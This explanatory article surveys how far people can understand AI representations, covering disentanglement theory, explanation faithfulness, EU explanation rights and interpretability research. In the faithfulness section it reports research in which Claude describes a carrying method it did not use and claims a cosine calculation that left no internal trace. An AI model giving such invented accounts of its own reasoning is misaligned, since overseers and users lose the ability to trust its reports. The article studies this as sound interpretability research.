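# How far people can understand the representations that AI systems learn

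## What a learned representation is, and what it means to understand one

Machine learning fits a computer program to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand. Most current AI systems, from image classifiers to chatbots, are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with adjustable constants called weights. A training procedure changes the weights until the output scores well on some objective. Between input and output, the network turns a photograph or a sentence into intermediate numbers, which are its representation of the input. Engineers choose the objective and the layout of the network, but they usually do not choose what these numbers stand for. Researchers in computer science, philosophy and psychology study how far people can work out what the numbers stand for after training, and how far a system can use them to convey information to a person.

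### From a picture to activations

A picture of six by six pixels shows one square on a black background. The square can be small or large, dim or bright, and anywhere in the frame. A computer stores this picture as a list of 36 numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, multiplies each of the 36 numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common function replaces every negative sum with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on this picture. The activations of a whole layer of neurons are a = σ(Wx + b), where x is the list of pixels, W is a table of weights with one row per neuron, b is the list of constants and σ is the fixed function. The next layer takes a as its input and repeats the calculation with different weights.

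Suppose neuron A has a weight of 1 on every pixel and a constant of zero. A square two pixels wide with brightness 0.9 covers four pixels, so A's activation is 4 × 0.9 = 3.6. Neuron B has a weight of +1 on the right half of the frame and −1 on the left half. If the square lies entirely on the right, B's activation is also 3.6. If it lies entirely on the left, the sum is −3.6 and the activation is 0. The layer turns 36 pixels into the pair (3.6, 3.6) or (3.6, 0).

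Neuron B is easy to describe, since its activation is above zero when more light falls on the right than on the left. Neuron A is harder to describe because it measures total light, which mixes size with brightness. A square three pixels wide with brightness 0.4 covers nine pixels, so it also gives 3.6. A person might see "a small bright square", but no number in this layer stands for "small".

Researchers use larger collections of this kind to check what activations depend on. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 images drawn by a program, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 orientations and 32 by 32 positions. All the shapes are white, so brightness does not vary.

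Chatbots run on the same sort of arithmetic at a much larger scale. Their networks, called transformers, split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a long list of numbers for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of networks, writes out how a layer updates these lists. The layer first adds the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens. It then adds to the result the output of a small network of neurons like A and B. The activations at any depth are therefore the original input numbers plus everything the layers so far have added.

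### Features and concepts

A feature is one component or direction of a representation, whether or not a person can say what it stands for. A component can be a single neuron, while a direction is a weighted combination of several. In the small example, A minus B is 3.6 for the square on the left and 0 for the same square on the right, so the combination indicates "left", which neither neuron does alone.

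Researchers use the word "feature" loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, and nodes in the subnetworks behind a behaviour among its meanings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point to a deeper confusion, which is that the word sometimes means a part of the model, such as a direction among its activations, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle and the thing it represents the content. A feature, as defined above, is a vehicle, and what it represents is a separate question.

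A concept is a category or property that a person can recognise and often name, such as "square", "on the right" or "sarcastic". Barez and colleagues use the word more widely, for any distinct and reusable unit of information, including units for which people have no description. They reserve "feature" for structures that correspond to a concept. The narrower sense of "concept" and a wider sense of "feature" are more useful for studying what people can understand, because we can then ask whether features match concepts instead of assuming that they do.

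Barez and colleagues give a neuron for "blue" as an example of a representation that matches a human concept. Its activation is large whenever the word "blue" occurs and close to zero otherwise, and changing the activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from blue things. Few neurons match a concept this clearly, and even good evidence of this kind does not settle whether the network represents the concept as people understand it. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, explains this using the old distinction between a concept's extension and its meaning. The extension is the set of things that fall under the concept, while the meaning includes what follows from it, for instance that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. A neuron that is active on every aeroplane in a set of photographs shares the extension of "aeroplane" on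 those photographs, but the network may be detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars rather than a plane. Räz adds that some of what a network represents may be beyond human comprehension, in which case no human concept corresponds to it.

### Learning with labels and without them

In learning with labels, each training example comes with the right answer, usually supplied by people, such as "left" for one square and "right" for another. The training procedure compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. This links the output to a human word but does not specify what the earlier layers should represent. Räz discusses a network that learned to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. According to the researchers who examined it, the network also developed a detector for aeroplanes, which were not among the classes it had to predict.

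Unsupervised learning does without the answers. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) defines it as the case in which there are inputs alone and no targets. Its simplest neural version is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. An encoder f turns the input x into a shorter list of numbers, and a decoder g tries to rebuild the input from that list. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data*, give the usual objective, which is to choose f and g so as to make the following sum as small as possible:

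Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖²

Each term is the squared distance between one example and its reconstruction. With the six-by-six pictures, f might compress 36 numbers into four. Four are enough in principle, since the square's width, brightness, column and row determine the whole picture. But the sum depends only on the pixels and their reconstructions, so using those four quantities makes it no smaller than using four others from which the decoder can redraw the square equally well.

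If f and g only multiply and add, without the fixed function σ, the autoencoder does much the same thing as principal component analysis, a much older statistical method that finds the best linear summary of a data set. With σ, an autoencoder can learn curved and more intricate codes.

Language models also learn mostly without purpose-written labels. They predict the next token of a text, or a hidden one, and the text itself supplies the answer. Esser and colleagues show the appeal of learning without labels in a toy problem, where points come from two intersecting discs in three-dimensional space and only 15 are labelled by disc. A classifier trained on those 15 alone reached 70% accuracy. When a network first learned a representation from unlabelled points, by giving similar codes to altered copies of the same point, a classifier built on that representation became more accurate as the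 number of unlabelled points grew from 10 to 1,000. The representation is judged here by how well it supports prediction, not by how easily people can understand it, and Esser and colleagues describe the representations that deep networks learn as inherently neither transparent nor interpretable.

### Message, reasons and internal code

A person who deals with such a system may want to understand its message, the reasons for the message, or the internal code behind both. For example, a robot arm might use neurons A and B to find the square. The message is "moving right", which appears on its screen. The reason is that more light falls on the right half of the frame. The internal code is the pair (3.6, 3.6), along with the fact that the second number controls the arm. Someone standing next to the arm needs the message, while an engineer who wants to know what the arm will do when a lamp reflects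 off the table needs the reason, and may have to study the code to find it.

With chatbots, the output is far easier to understand than the representations behind it. People talk to Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, in ordinary words, and it replies in ordinary words. In between, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains, the model processes long lists of numbers that nobody can easily decode. The fluency of a reply doesn't show what these numbers represent. It is also weak evidence that the model's stated reasons are its real ones, because a model that writes well can write a good account of reasons it did not have.

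An AI system's outputs can also be hard to understand. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can follow a chess program's move, but even a grandmaster may not understand the reason for it. A system that has learned to send signals to other systems may produce messages that aren't in any human language.

### Understandable to whom

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines human-interpretable representation learning as the problem of learning to map inputs to representations that a machine and a specific human stakeholder can use to communicate. The mapping, which may involve chance, takes an input x, a list of d numbers, to a representation z, a list of k numbers. Any autoencoder's encoder does the same, but this definition also requires that a particular person be able to use z to communicate, which makes it a definition of interpretability.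 The representation z can be part of the model's own computation, or a second program can extract it from the model afterwards.

Marconato and colleagues give a medical example. An explanation for a doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", meaning inside the layer of cells that lines an organ or covers the body, but the word is gibberish to the patient. The model, its prediction and its representation are the same in both cases, so what makes the explanation interpretable cannot lie in the model alone. Marconato and colleagues attribute the difference to the concepts each person has, which depend on background, expertise and the task. Perception also matters, since a colour-blind observer cannot use a distinction between certain wavelengths, however accurately the machine's output captures it.

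Interpretability depends on the reader and the task, but once those are fixed it can be measured, for example by testing how well that reader can predict the system's output on new inputs. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025) reports a similar position from Zhou and Danks, who treat interpretability as relative to an audience (engineers, users, or people affected by the system's decisions) and want researchers to measure it against that audience's goals. They also found no agreed criteria for doing so.

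The audience that matters most outside the laboratory is the non-expert, a person with no training in machine learning. A doctor or a chess grandmaster can be a non-expert in this sense. Much research on the insides of networks is meant for other readers. Williams and colleagues distinguish explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and they place mechanistic interpretability, the search for the mechanisms by which a network works, in the second group. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features from a large learned dictionary. Anthropic concedes that the outputs of its earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, are complex and that trained researchers have to interpret them carefully.

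Sharing concepts with a machine does not guarantee that a person will understand its explanations. Marconato and colleagues, who state formal conditions for a match between machine and human concepts, accept that a reader may still misunderstand an explanation because of inattention, confusion or too much information.

### Understandable and faithful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced a model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes it from plausibility, because a fluent, persuasive explanation can still fail to describe the computations that led to the output.

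A model's explanation of how it did a sum can be easy to understand but unfaithful to the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it adds 36 and 59. The paper reports two parallel paths, one that approximates the sum and one that works out its last digit exactly. When a user asks how it got 95, the model instead describes the method taught in school, which involves carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing them.

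An accurate description of a representation can still be hard to understand. A printout of a model's activations is exact, but a reader learns almost nothing from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to human readers. Even after experts have analysed the activations, most people may not understand the result. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized language models and found that they represent numbers as a generalised helix, a kind of spiral among the activations. They propose that the models add two numbers by manipulating their helices with what they call the "Clock" algorithm. Their experiments tie the helix causally to the models' sums, so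 this account describes the computation much better than "carry the 1" does, but it is much harder to follow for someone who has forgotten trigonometry.

Understanding and faithfulness can vary separately, so improving one need not improve the other. In the terms of Marconato and colleagues, understanding depends on how the concepts in an explanation relate to the person's concepts, while faithfulness depends on how those concepts relate to the model's internal representation. Neither property guarantees a correct answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can produce a faithful account of the reasoning that led to a wrong prediction.

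The explanations models give of their own reasoning are sometimes accurate and sometimes invented. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, Anthropic's researchers found features inside the model for the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When Claude wrote that it had calculated the cosine of a large number, they found no trace of a calculation. Someone who reads only the text cannot tell the two cases apart.

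Researchers cannot observe a model's whole decision process directly, so they judge the faithfulness of its explanations by proxies, and different proxies can give different results. One proxy is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations from every model tested improved these predictions, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the predictions that observers got wrong without them. The observers were themselves AI models, so these results don't establish how much the same explanations would help a person.

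## Why people need to understand what a learned system tells them

People have four main reasons to understand an AI system: to decide whether to rely on its output, to contest a decision about themselves, to correct the system, and to work alongside it. Someone who relies on an output mainly needs the message, someone who contests it needs the reasons, and an engineer who repairs the system may need the internal code. Some argue, especially in medicine, that understanding matters less than this, and that using a system is justified if it passes its tests, whether or not anyone knows how it works.

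### Relying on an output

When deciding on bail and parole, judges in the United States widely use COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a person is to be arrested after release. The score doesn't account for how serious the current crime is. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that judges are supposed to weigh that themselves alongside the score, and that many may not know this. A judge who doesn't know may be wrongly reassured by a low score for someone charged with a serious crime.

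To avoid this mistake, the judge has to understand what the number estimates and which facts it leaves out, and a list of the inputs would be enough for that. Deciding how far the gravity of the crime should shift the estimate is harder, because the judge would also need some idea of how the model weighs everything else.

Rudin uses "black box" both for models that are too complicated for anyone to understand and for models that a company keeps secret. COMPAS is secret, and if its owner published it, outsiders could at least see what goes into the score. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would help much less, because nobody would know what most of the numbers inside it stand for.

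Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as currently worded on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Deployers are the organisations that use a system, such as a bank or a hospital. Providers owe this duty to them, not to the people affected by the output, such as a loan applicant. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, but they must cover the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". A provider could apparently meet much of Article 13 with good test results and a clear manual.

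### Contesting a decision

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the court papers call CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When CK asked for an explanation, the firm gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But the information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good.

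Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people like CK to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them rests solely on automated processing. Article 22 lets them demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 12 requires the information to be concise, intelligible and in plain language. A court in Vienna, which had to enforce CK's right, appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert's list included the mathematical formula, CK's value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule so that she could check hers.

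In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that a firm that assesses a person's credit automatically must describe to them the procedure and principles "actually applied", however complex the calculation. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the firm used, and how. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

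The ruling requires an explanation to be both understandable and faithful. A formula may be perfectly faithful, but most people can't understand it. CK had the opposite problem, since "equal weighting" is easy to understand but her good score did not fit the refusal. The Court said that if the firm's real assessment differed from the one it had sent her, the firm had to explain how it reached the real one.

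Knowing which data a system used is useful even without knowing how the model works. COMPAS needs more than 130 entries about each person, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error. (If the errors are independent, the share is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.) A defendant can correct a wrong date of birth only if they know it is on the form.

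The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, the firm might tell her that she would have passed with three years at the same address instead of one. It can find this out by changing the entry and running the system again, whether the system is a neural network or a simple formula. This would give CK a reason she could dispute, without anyone having to decode the system's representation. But the firm chooses which changes to report, and CK would still not know whether her address was a proxy for something else, such as her ethnic origin.

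The AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. Under *Article 86* (as published by the AI Act Service Desk), a person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including employment, education and credit, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it can cover a loan refusal by a bank clerk who relied on a score. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it campaigned for Article 86, argues that people cannot challenge unfair or mistaken decisions if they cannot see why a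 company made them. According to a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the practical effect is likely to be limited, partly because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment to the AI Act in force since 27 July 2026, delays the high-risk duties, including those in Article 13. For stand-alone systems under Annex III, including those for credit assessment, the duties start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, Article 13 now applies from 2 August 2028. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no such delay for Article 86, which therefore seems to have applied since 2 August 2026.

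That date may mean little in practice. The rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Most systems that reach the market before then will be exempt from the high-risk requirements unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For now, someone like CK has to rely on the GDPR. The Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR too, but they were still under negotiation when the AI amendment passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

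### Correcting the system

Rudin took part in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data were messy and included free-text repair tickets, accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s, and reports from a new programme of manhole inspections. When the data were held fixed, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team made much larger gains by interpreting the models' results and then reprocessing the data, because interpreting the results exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate models they found used only a few meaningful features.

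A pattern in medical data can be real but misleading. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowers their death rate. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to admit could turn away people in serious danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate but transparent model, in which they could adjust the weight on asthma by hand.

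A correction like this needs someone who knows medicine to recognize that the pattern is dangerous, which is possible only if the pattern is expressed in terms doctors use. Someone also has to find what to change. In the transparent model, asthma has its own weight, but in a neural network its influence may pass through many weights that also do other jobs. An engineer then has to find the relevant part of the network's internal code or retrain the network on better data.

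### Whether tested accuracy is enough

The opposing view is that careful testing can justify using a system that nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure why it works. Convincing explanations, on the other hand, have harmed patients. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. If trials are a better guide than theories, choosing a less accurate model because doctors can understand it puts patients at risk. In its bluntest form, this view holds that putting interpretability first may be a "lethal prejudice", a claim that *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard,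 2022) reports and disputes.

Even for accurate systems, the view requires developers to specify the exact task, test the system on data from several settings, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. On this view, the pneumonia network correctly estimated who was likely to die under current practice, and the mistake would be to use that estimate to decide who needs intensive care. This seems right, but someone still has to notice that these are different questions, and looking at how asthma affects the model's estimates is a quick way to do so. A trial could also reveal the problem, though perhaps after some patients had been harmed.

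Rudin disputes the premise that making a model interpretable makes it less accurate. When the data are a table of meaningful entries, simple and complex models often perform about equally well. For example, a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. If a readable model predicts equally well, a court has little reason to use an unreadable one.

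Rudin objects to adding explanations to black boxes because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. Any simpler account must be wrong somewhere, and a reader can't tell where. Even an explanation that matches the model's predictions may give the wrong reasons. Criminal history and age are correlated with race in the American data, so the rule "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the output of a model that never uses race. Defenders of tested accuracy similarly observe that people can rationalise almost any decision after the fact.

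Rudin's evidence is strongest for tables of data. She argues that image recognition can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy, and reports no high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. But the paper dates from 2018, and nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a current chatbot does. Such systems are usually opaque, so the choice is between an imperfect explanation and no explanation.

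In an earlier draft of *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley and colleagues argue that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, and that this preference alone gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. A more accurate system doesn't help patients if doctors ignore it. This is a good practical point, but it doesn't show that the doctors' preference is wise, and better evidence from trials might change that preference.

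Tested accuracy mainly helps people decide whether to rely on a system. A hospital that knows a scanner's error rate may have all it needs to decide whether to buy it. But if assessments are right for 95% of customers, CK still can't tell whether she is one of the other 5%, and she can't use the error rate to challenge her own assessment.

### Working with a proof that nobody has read in full

Mathematics now has a proof that is correct beyond reasonable doubt but that people are far from understanding. The Riemann hypothesis, formulated in 1859, says that all the non-trivial zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, which limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from its expected value. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the release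 included a four-page note but no paper. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than five years of nonstop reading to get through it.

Nobody had to read the whole proof to know that it was correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent checking programs had accepted the result. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

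A program can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement expresses what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Medicine and credit scoring have no comparable check. A trial covers only a sample of patients, and "creditworthy" has no formal definition that a computer could check a score against.

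Understanding the proof would help mathematicians see which ideas it depends on, try them on other problems and take part in later work, whether with colleagues or with AI systems, though it would hardly make the theorem more certain. Rubinstein has begun a guide to the proof, written with Claude and two other AI systems, Codex and Gemini. The second draft is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in the language of classical number theory, none of which the guide proves outright.

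A mathematician who wants to help with one of the thirteen has to understand what it states and how it fits into the argument, but doesn't need to know how Claude represents a prime number. This kind of coordination requires messages in a shared vocabulary and enough of the reasons to divide up the work. Mistakes in the guide are also more tolerable than mistakes in a credit firm's explanation, because readers can still test each step against the checked proof.

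A shortened proof of 76,000 lines appeared on 25 November. Reading it at the same pace would take about nine days. Radar Digital noted that day, in *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), that a complete human explanation was still missing. A shorter proof is easier to study, but a reader must still work out which steps contain the main ideas.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has experimental rules for 2027 that require a video of an author explaining each submitted paper. Authors may use AI in their work, but the programme committee is concerned that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. A paper can meet the requirement if one author can explain the result, even if most readers could not follow it.

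## Why training without labels leaves the meaning of features open

In the transparent pneumonia model, a doctor could find the weight on asthma because asthma was a named entry in the data. An autoencoder that learns from pictures alone has no named entries, and pictures alone are generally not enough to recover the factors that vary between them, such as size and brightness. Researchers hoped that, because these factors are what vary, the autoencoder's features would still come to stand for them. They call a representation disentangled when each feature depends on only one factor.

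### Two codes for the same pictures

Suppose the squares on a black background from the earlier example vary only in size and brightness. Let z1 be size and z2 brightness, both measured in standard deviations from the average, so that z1 = 1 is a fairly large square and z2 = −1 a fairly dim one. Suppose also that the two are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A decoder g produces the picture g(z1, z2).

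Now define two other numbers:

u1 = (z1 + z2)/√2

u2 = (z2 − z1)/√2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. A large, bright square, (1, 1), becomes about (1.41, 0), and a large, dim square, (1, −1), becomes about (0, −1.41). The two squares differ only in brightness, which changes only the second number in the original code but both numbers in the rotated code. A high u1 means the square is large and bright, similar to the total light that neuron A measured. A high u2 means the square is bright for its size.

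The rotated pair has the same statistics as the original. Both u1 and u2 have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of z2 and z1, which is zero. Because u1 and u2 are jointly normal, zero covariance means they are independent.

The pictures stay the same too, provided the decoder changes to match. Since z1 = (u1 − u2)/√2 and z2 = (u1 + u2)/√2, a second decoder can compute the size and brightness from u1 and u2 and then produce the same picture as g. Both systems therefore give every picture the same probability, so more pictures would not help distinguish them. If a method trained only on the pictures learns size and brightness rather than u1 and u2, that must be due to the method itself or to chance.

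### The impossibility theorem

The problem is not peculiar to bell curves or to two factors, as Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved. Let z be a list of d independent factors, with d greater than 1 and density p(z) = p(z1)p(z2)…p(zd). Then there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while

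∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere.

In words, changing any one of the original factors changes every number in the new code.

The proof builds f in steps. The first step replaces each factor with its percentile, and the second turns the percentiles into standard normal values. A matrix A with no zero entries then rotates these values, so that each new number mixes all the old ones. As in the example, the results are still independent and standard normal. Undoing the first two steps then gives the numbers their original distributions again. If F is the percentile step and N the step to normal values, f(z) = F⁻¹(N⁻¹(A N(F(z)))). For example, size and brightness might be spread evenly over a range instead of following a bell curve. A square at the 84th percentile on both has normal values of about (1, 1), which rotate to (1.41, 0), so it ends up at the 92nd percentile on one new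 feature and the 50th on the other. There are infinitely many suitable matrices, so there are infinitely many such functions f.

Suppose a method finds a representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z. The same pictures could have come from a process whose factors are f(z), and with respect to those the representation is completely entangled. The method uses only the pictures, so it must fail in at least one of the two cases. Locatello and colleagues accept that this may not surprise specialists. Statisticians had shown by 1999 that nobody can, in general, recover independent sources after an arbitrary nonlinear mixing, although they can be recovered when the mixing is linear and the sources are not normally distributed.

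The theorem rules out any method that learns disentangled features from arbitrary data without labels or assumptions. A method may still succeed without labels, but only if it favours some codes over others and the favoured code matches the real factors in the kind of data it is used on. Researchers call such built-in preferences inductive biases. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing methods have the right ones.

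### The variational autoencoder and beta-VAE

Most attempts start from the variational autoencoder, or VAE. For each picture x, its encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for every feature, rather than a single value. The program draws a random value from each of these distributions, and the decoder tries to rebuild the picture from the resulting noisy code z. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the pictures:

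E[log p(x|z)] − β KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the decoder rebuilds the picture. In the second term, q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for that picture, p(z) is a fixed reference distribution (usually independent standard normals), and KL measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). The ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins and colleagues introduced the beta-VAE, which sets β above 1.

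For a single feature, the KL term is ½(μ² + σ² − log σ² − 1). A feature with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every picture has a KL term of zero, but it is pure noise, so the decoder cannot use it. A feature that gives a picture μ = 1 and σ = 0.1 has a KL term of about 2.3, and multiplying by β = 4 raises the penalty to 9.2. Training therefore keeps a feature only if it improves the rebuilt picture enough to offset its penalty. Researchers hoped this would lead each feature to represent a single factor.

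Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, split the average penalty into the amount of information the code carries about the picture and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the reference. A larger β therefore also pushes the features towards independence. Several later methods penalise dependence between features directly. But u1 and u2 are independent too, so a preference for independence cannot rule them out.

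### More than 12,000 trained networks

In the 2018 study, Locatello and colleagues tested six methods of this family, including the beta-VAE. For each method, they trained networks on seven data sets, using six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds per strength, for a total of more than 12,000 networks. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. The data sets were dSprites, three altered versions of it (one with patches of Munch's *The Scream* as background), and three collections of pictures of objects. Every network had the same layout and ten features.

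The scores came from six measures of disentanglement. One of them, the mutual information gap, finds the two features that carry the most information about a given factor and measures how much more the first carries than the second, scaled so that the best possible score is 1. On the squares, the pair (z1, z2) would score 1, while (u1, u2) would score 0 because u1 and u2 reveal equally much about size.

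On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. In many cases, a run with a lucky seed and a poor penalty strength scored higher than a run with an unlucky seed and a good penalty strength. The same program, trained on the same pictures, could produce a representation that separated the factors fairly well or one that mixed them together. Sparse autoencoders also learn partly different features from run to run.

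An engineer who trains 50 networks can't use disentanglement scores to pick the best one without labels, because computing the scores requires the true factors. Locatello and colleagues looked for other ways to choose. They found no consistent relation between disentanglement and quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error. They also tried taking the settings that had scored best in one case and using them in another. With the same data and measure but a new seed, this did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9%, barely better than picking at random, when the measure changed too.

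Different measures can also rank the same networks differently. The 2020 paper compares two networks whose features look about equally clean to the eye. The first scored higher than the second on the mutual information gap (0.66 against 0.33) but lower on another measure (0.77 against 0.94).

The researchers also found no reliable sign that disentangled features help a later classifier learn from fewer examples. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of the networks were well disentangled. They used only simple, static pictures and did not test whether people found disentangled features easier to interpret. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on these six methods, but others that use more information or better-chosen biases may still work.

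### Ways to break the tie

The VAE has an unintended bias toward some rotations of its code. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, show that the ideal version of its objective is the same for every rotation. In practice, programmers let the encoder set the amount of noise in each feature but do not let noise correlate between features. They probably adopted this restriction to simplify the calculations, but it makes the objective differ between rotations.

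Rolínek and his co-authors give an example in which a decoder turns two features, x and y, into the three numbers 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise of variance σx² in x adds 50σx² to the squared error, because 4² + 3² + 5² = 50, while noise of variance σy² in y adds only 3σy². The KL penalty in effect limits total precision, so the error is lowest when x is encoded precisely and y less precisely. With the best split, the error is about 24.5 in suitable units. After a rotation of 45 degrees, both features contain some of x, so both must be fairly precise, and the error is at least 52.4. Training therefore favours the original axes, much as principal component analysis would.

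On dSprites, the beta-VAE had an average disentanglement score of 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Rolínek and colleagues allowed the noise to correlate, the score fell to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The accidental effect of keeping the noise uncorrelated therefore seems to explain much of the beta-VAE's advantage. But this effect favours directions along which the pictures vary by different amounts, and people may not have words for those directions. In a photograph of a face, changing the background alters far more pixels than a smile does. And if size and brightness affected the pixels equally and separately, training would not favour any rotation of their directions over another.

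Extra information can also help decide between the codes. Locatello and colleagues suggest letting a system interact with a scene, telling it which pictures belong together, or using the order of events in time. Suppose the squares come in pairs, and the system is told that exactly one factor differs within each pair, but not which factor or what it is called. A pair made up of a large bright square and a large dim one then rules out the rotated code, because both of that code's numbers change between the two squares.

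Data from varied environments can also rule out the rotated pair. Imagine a second room in which the standard deviation of brightness is 2 instead of 1. Size and brightness are still independent there, but u1 and u2 now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6. A method that requires features to be independent in both rooms must therefore reject the rotated pair. This works only if someone records which room each picture came from and the same decoder fits both rooms.

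Classes can serve the same purpose as the rooms. In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025) consider pictures that have a class label, such as "shark" or "turtle", but no labels for the underlying concepts. In their illustration, sharks go with "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles with "shell" and "ocean". They prove that, under certain conditions, comparing two classes separates the concepts that only one of them has from all the concepts of the other. The features recovered for "predator" and "sleek body" do not change when "shell" or "ocean" does. Separating "predator" from "sleek body" would take more classes. If the classes are diverse enough, each concept that depends on class can be recovered separately, though the order and scale of the concepts remain unknown.

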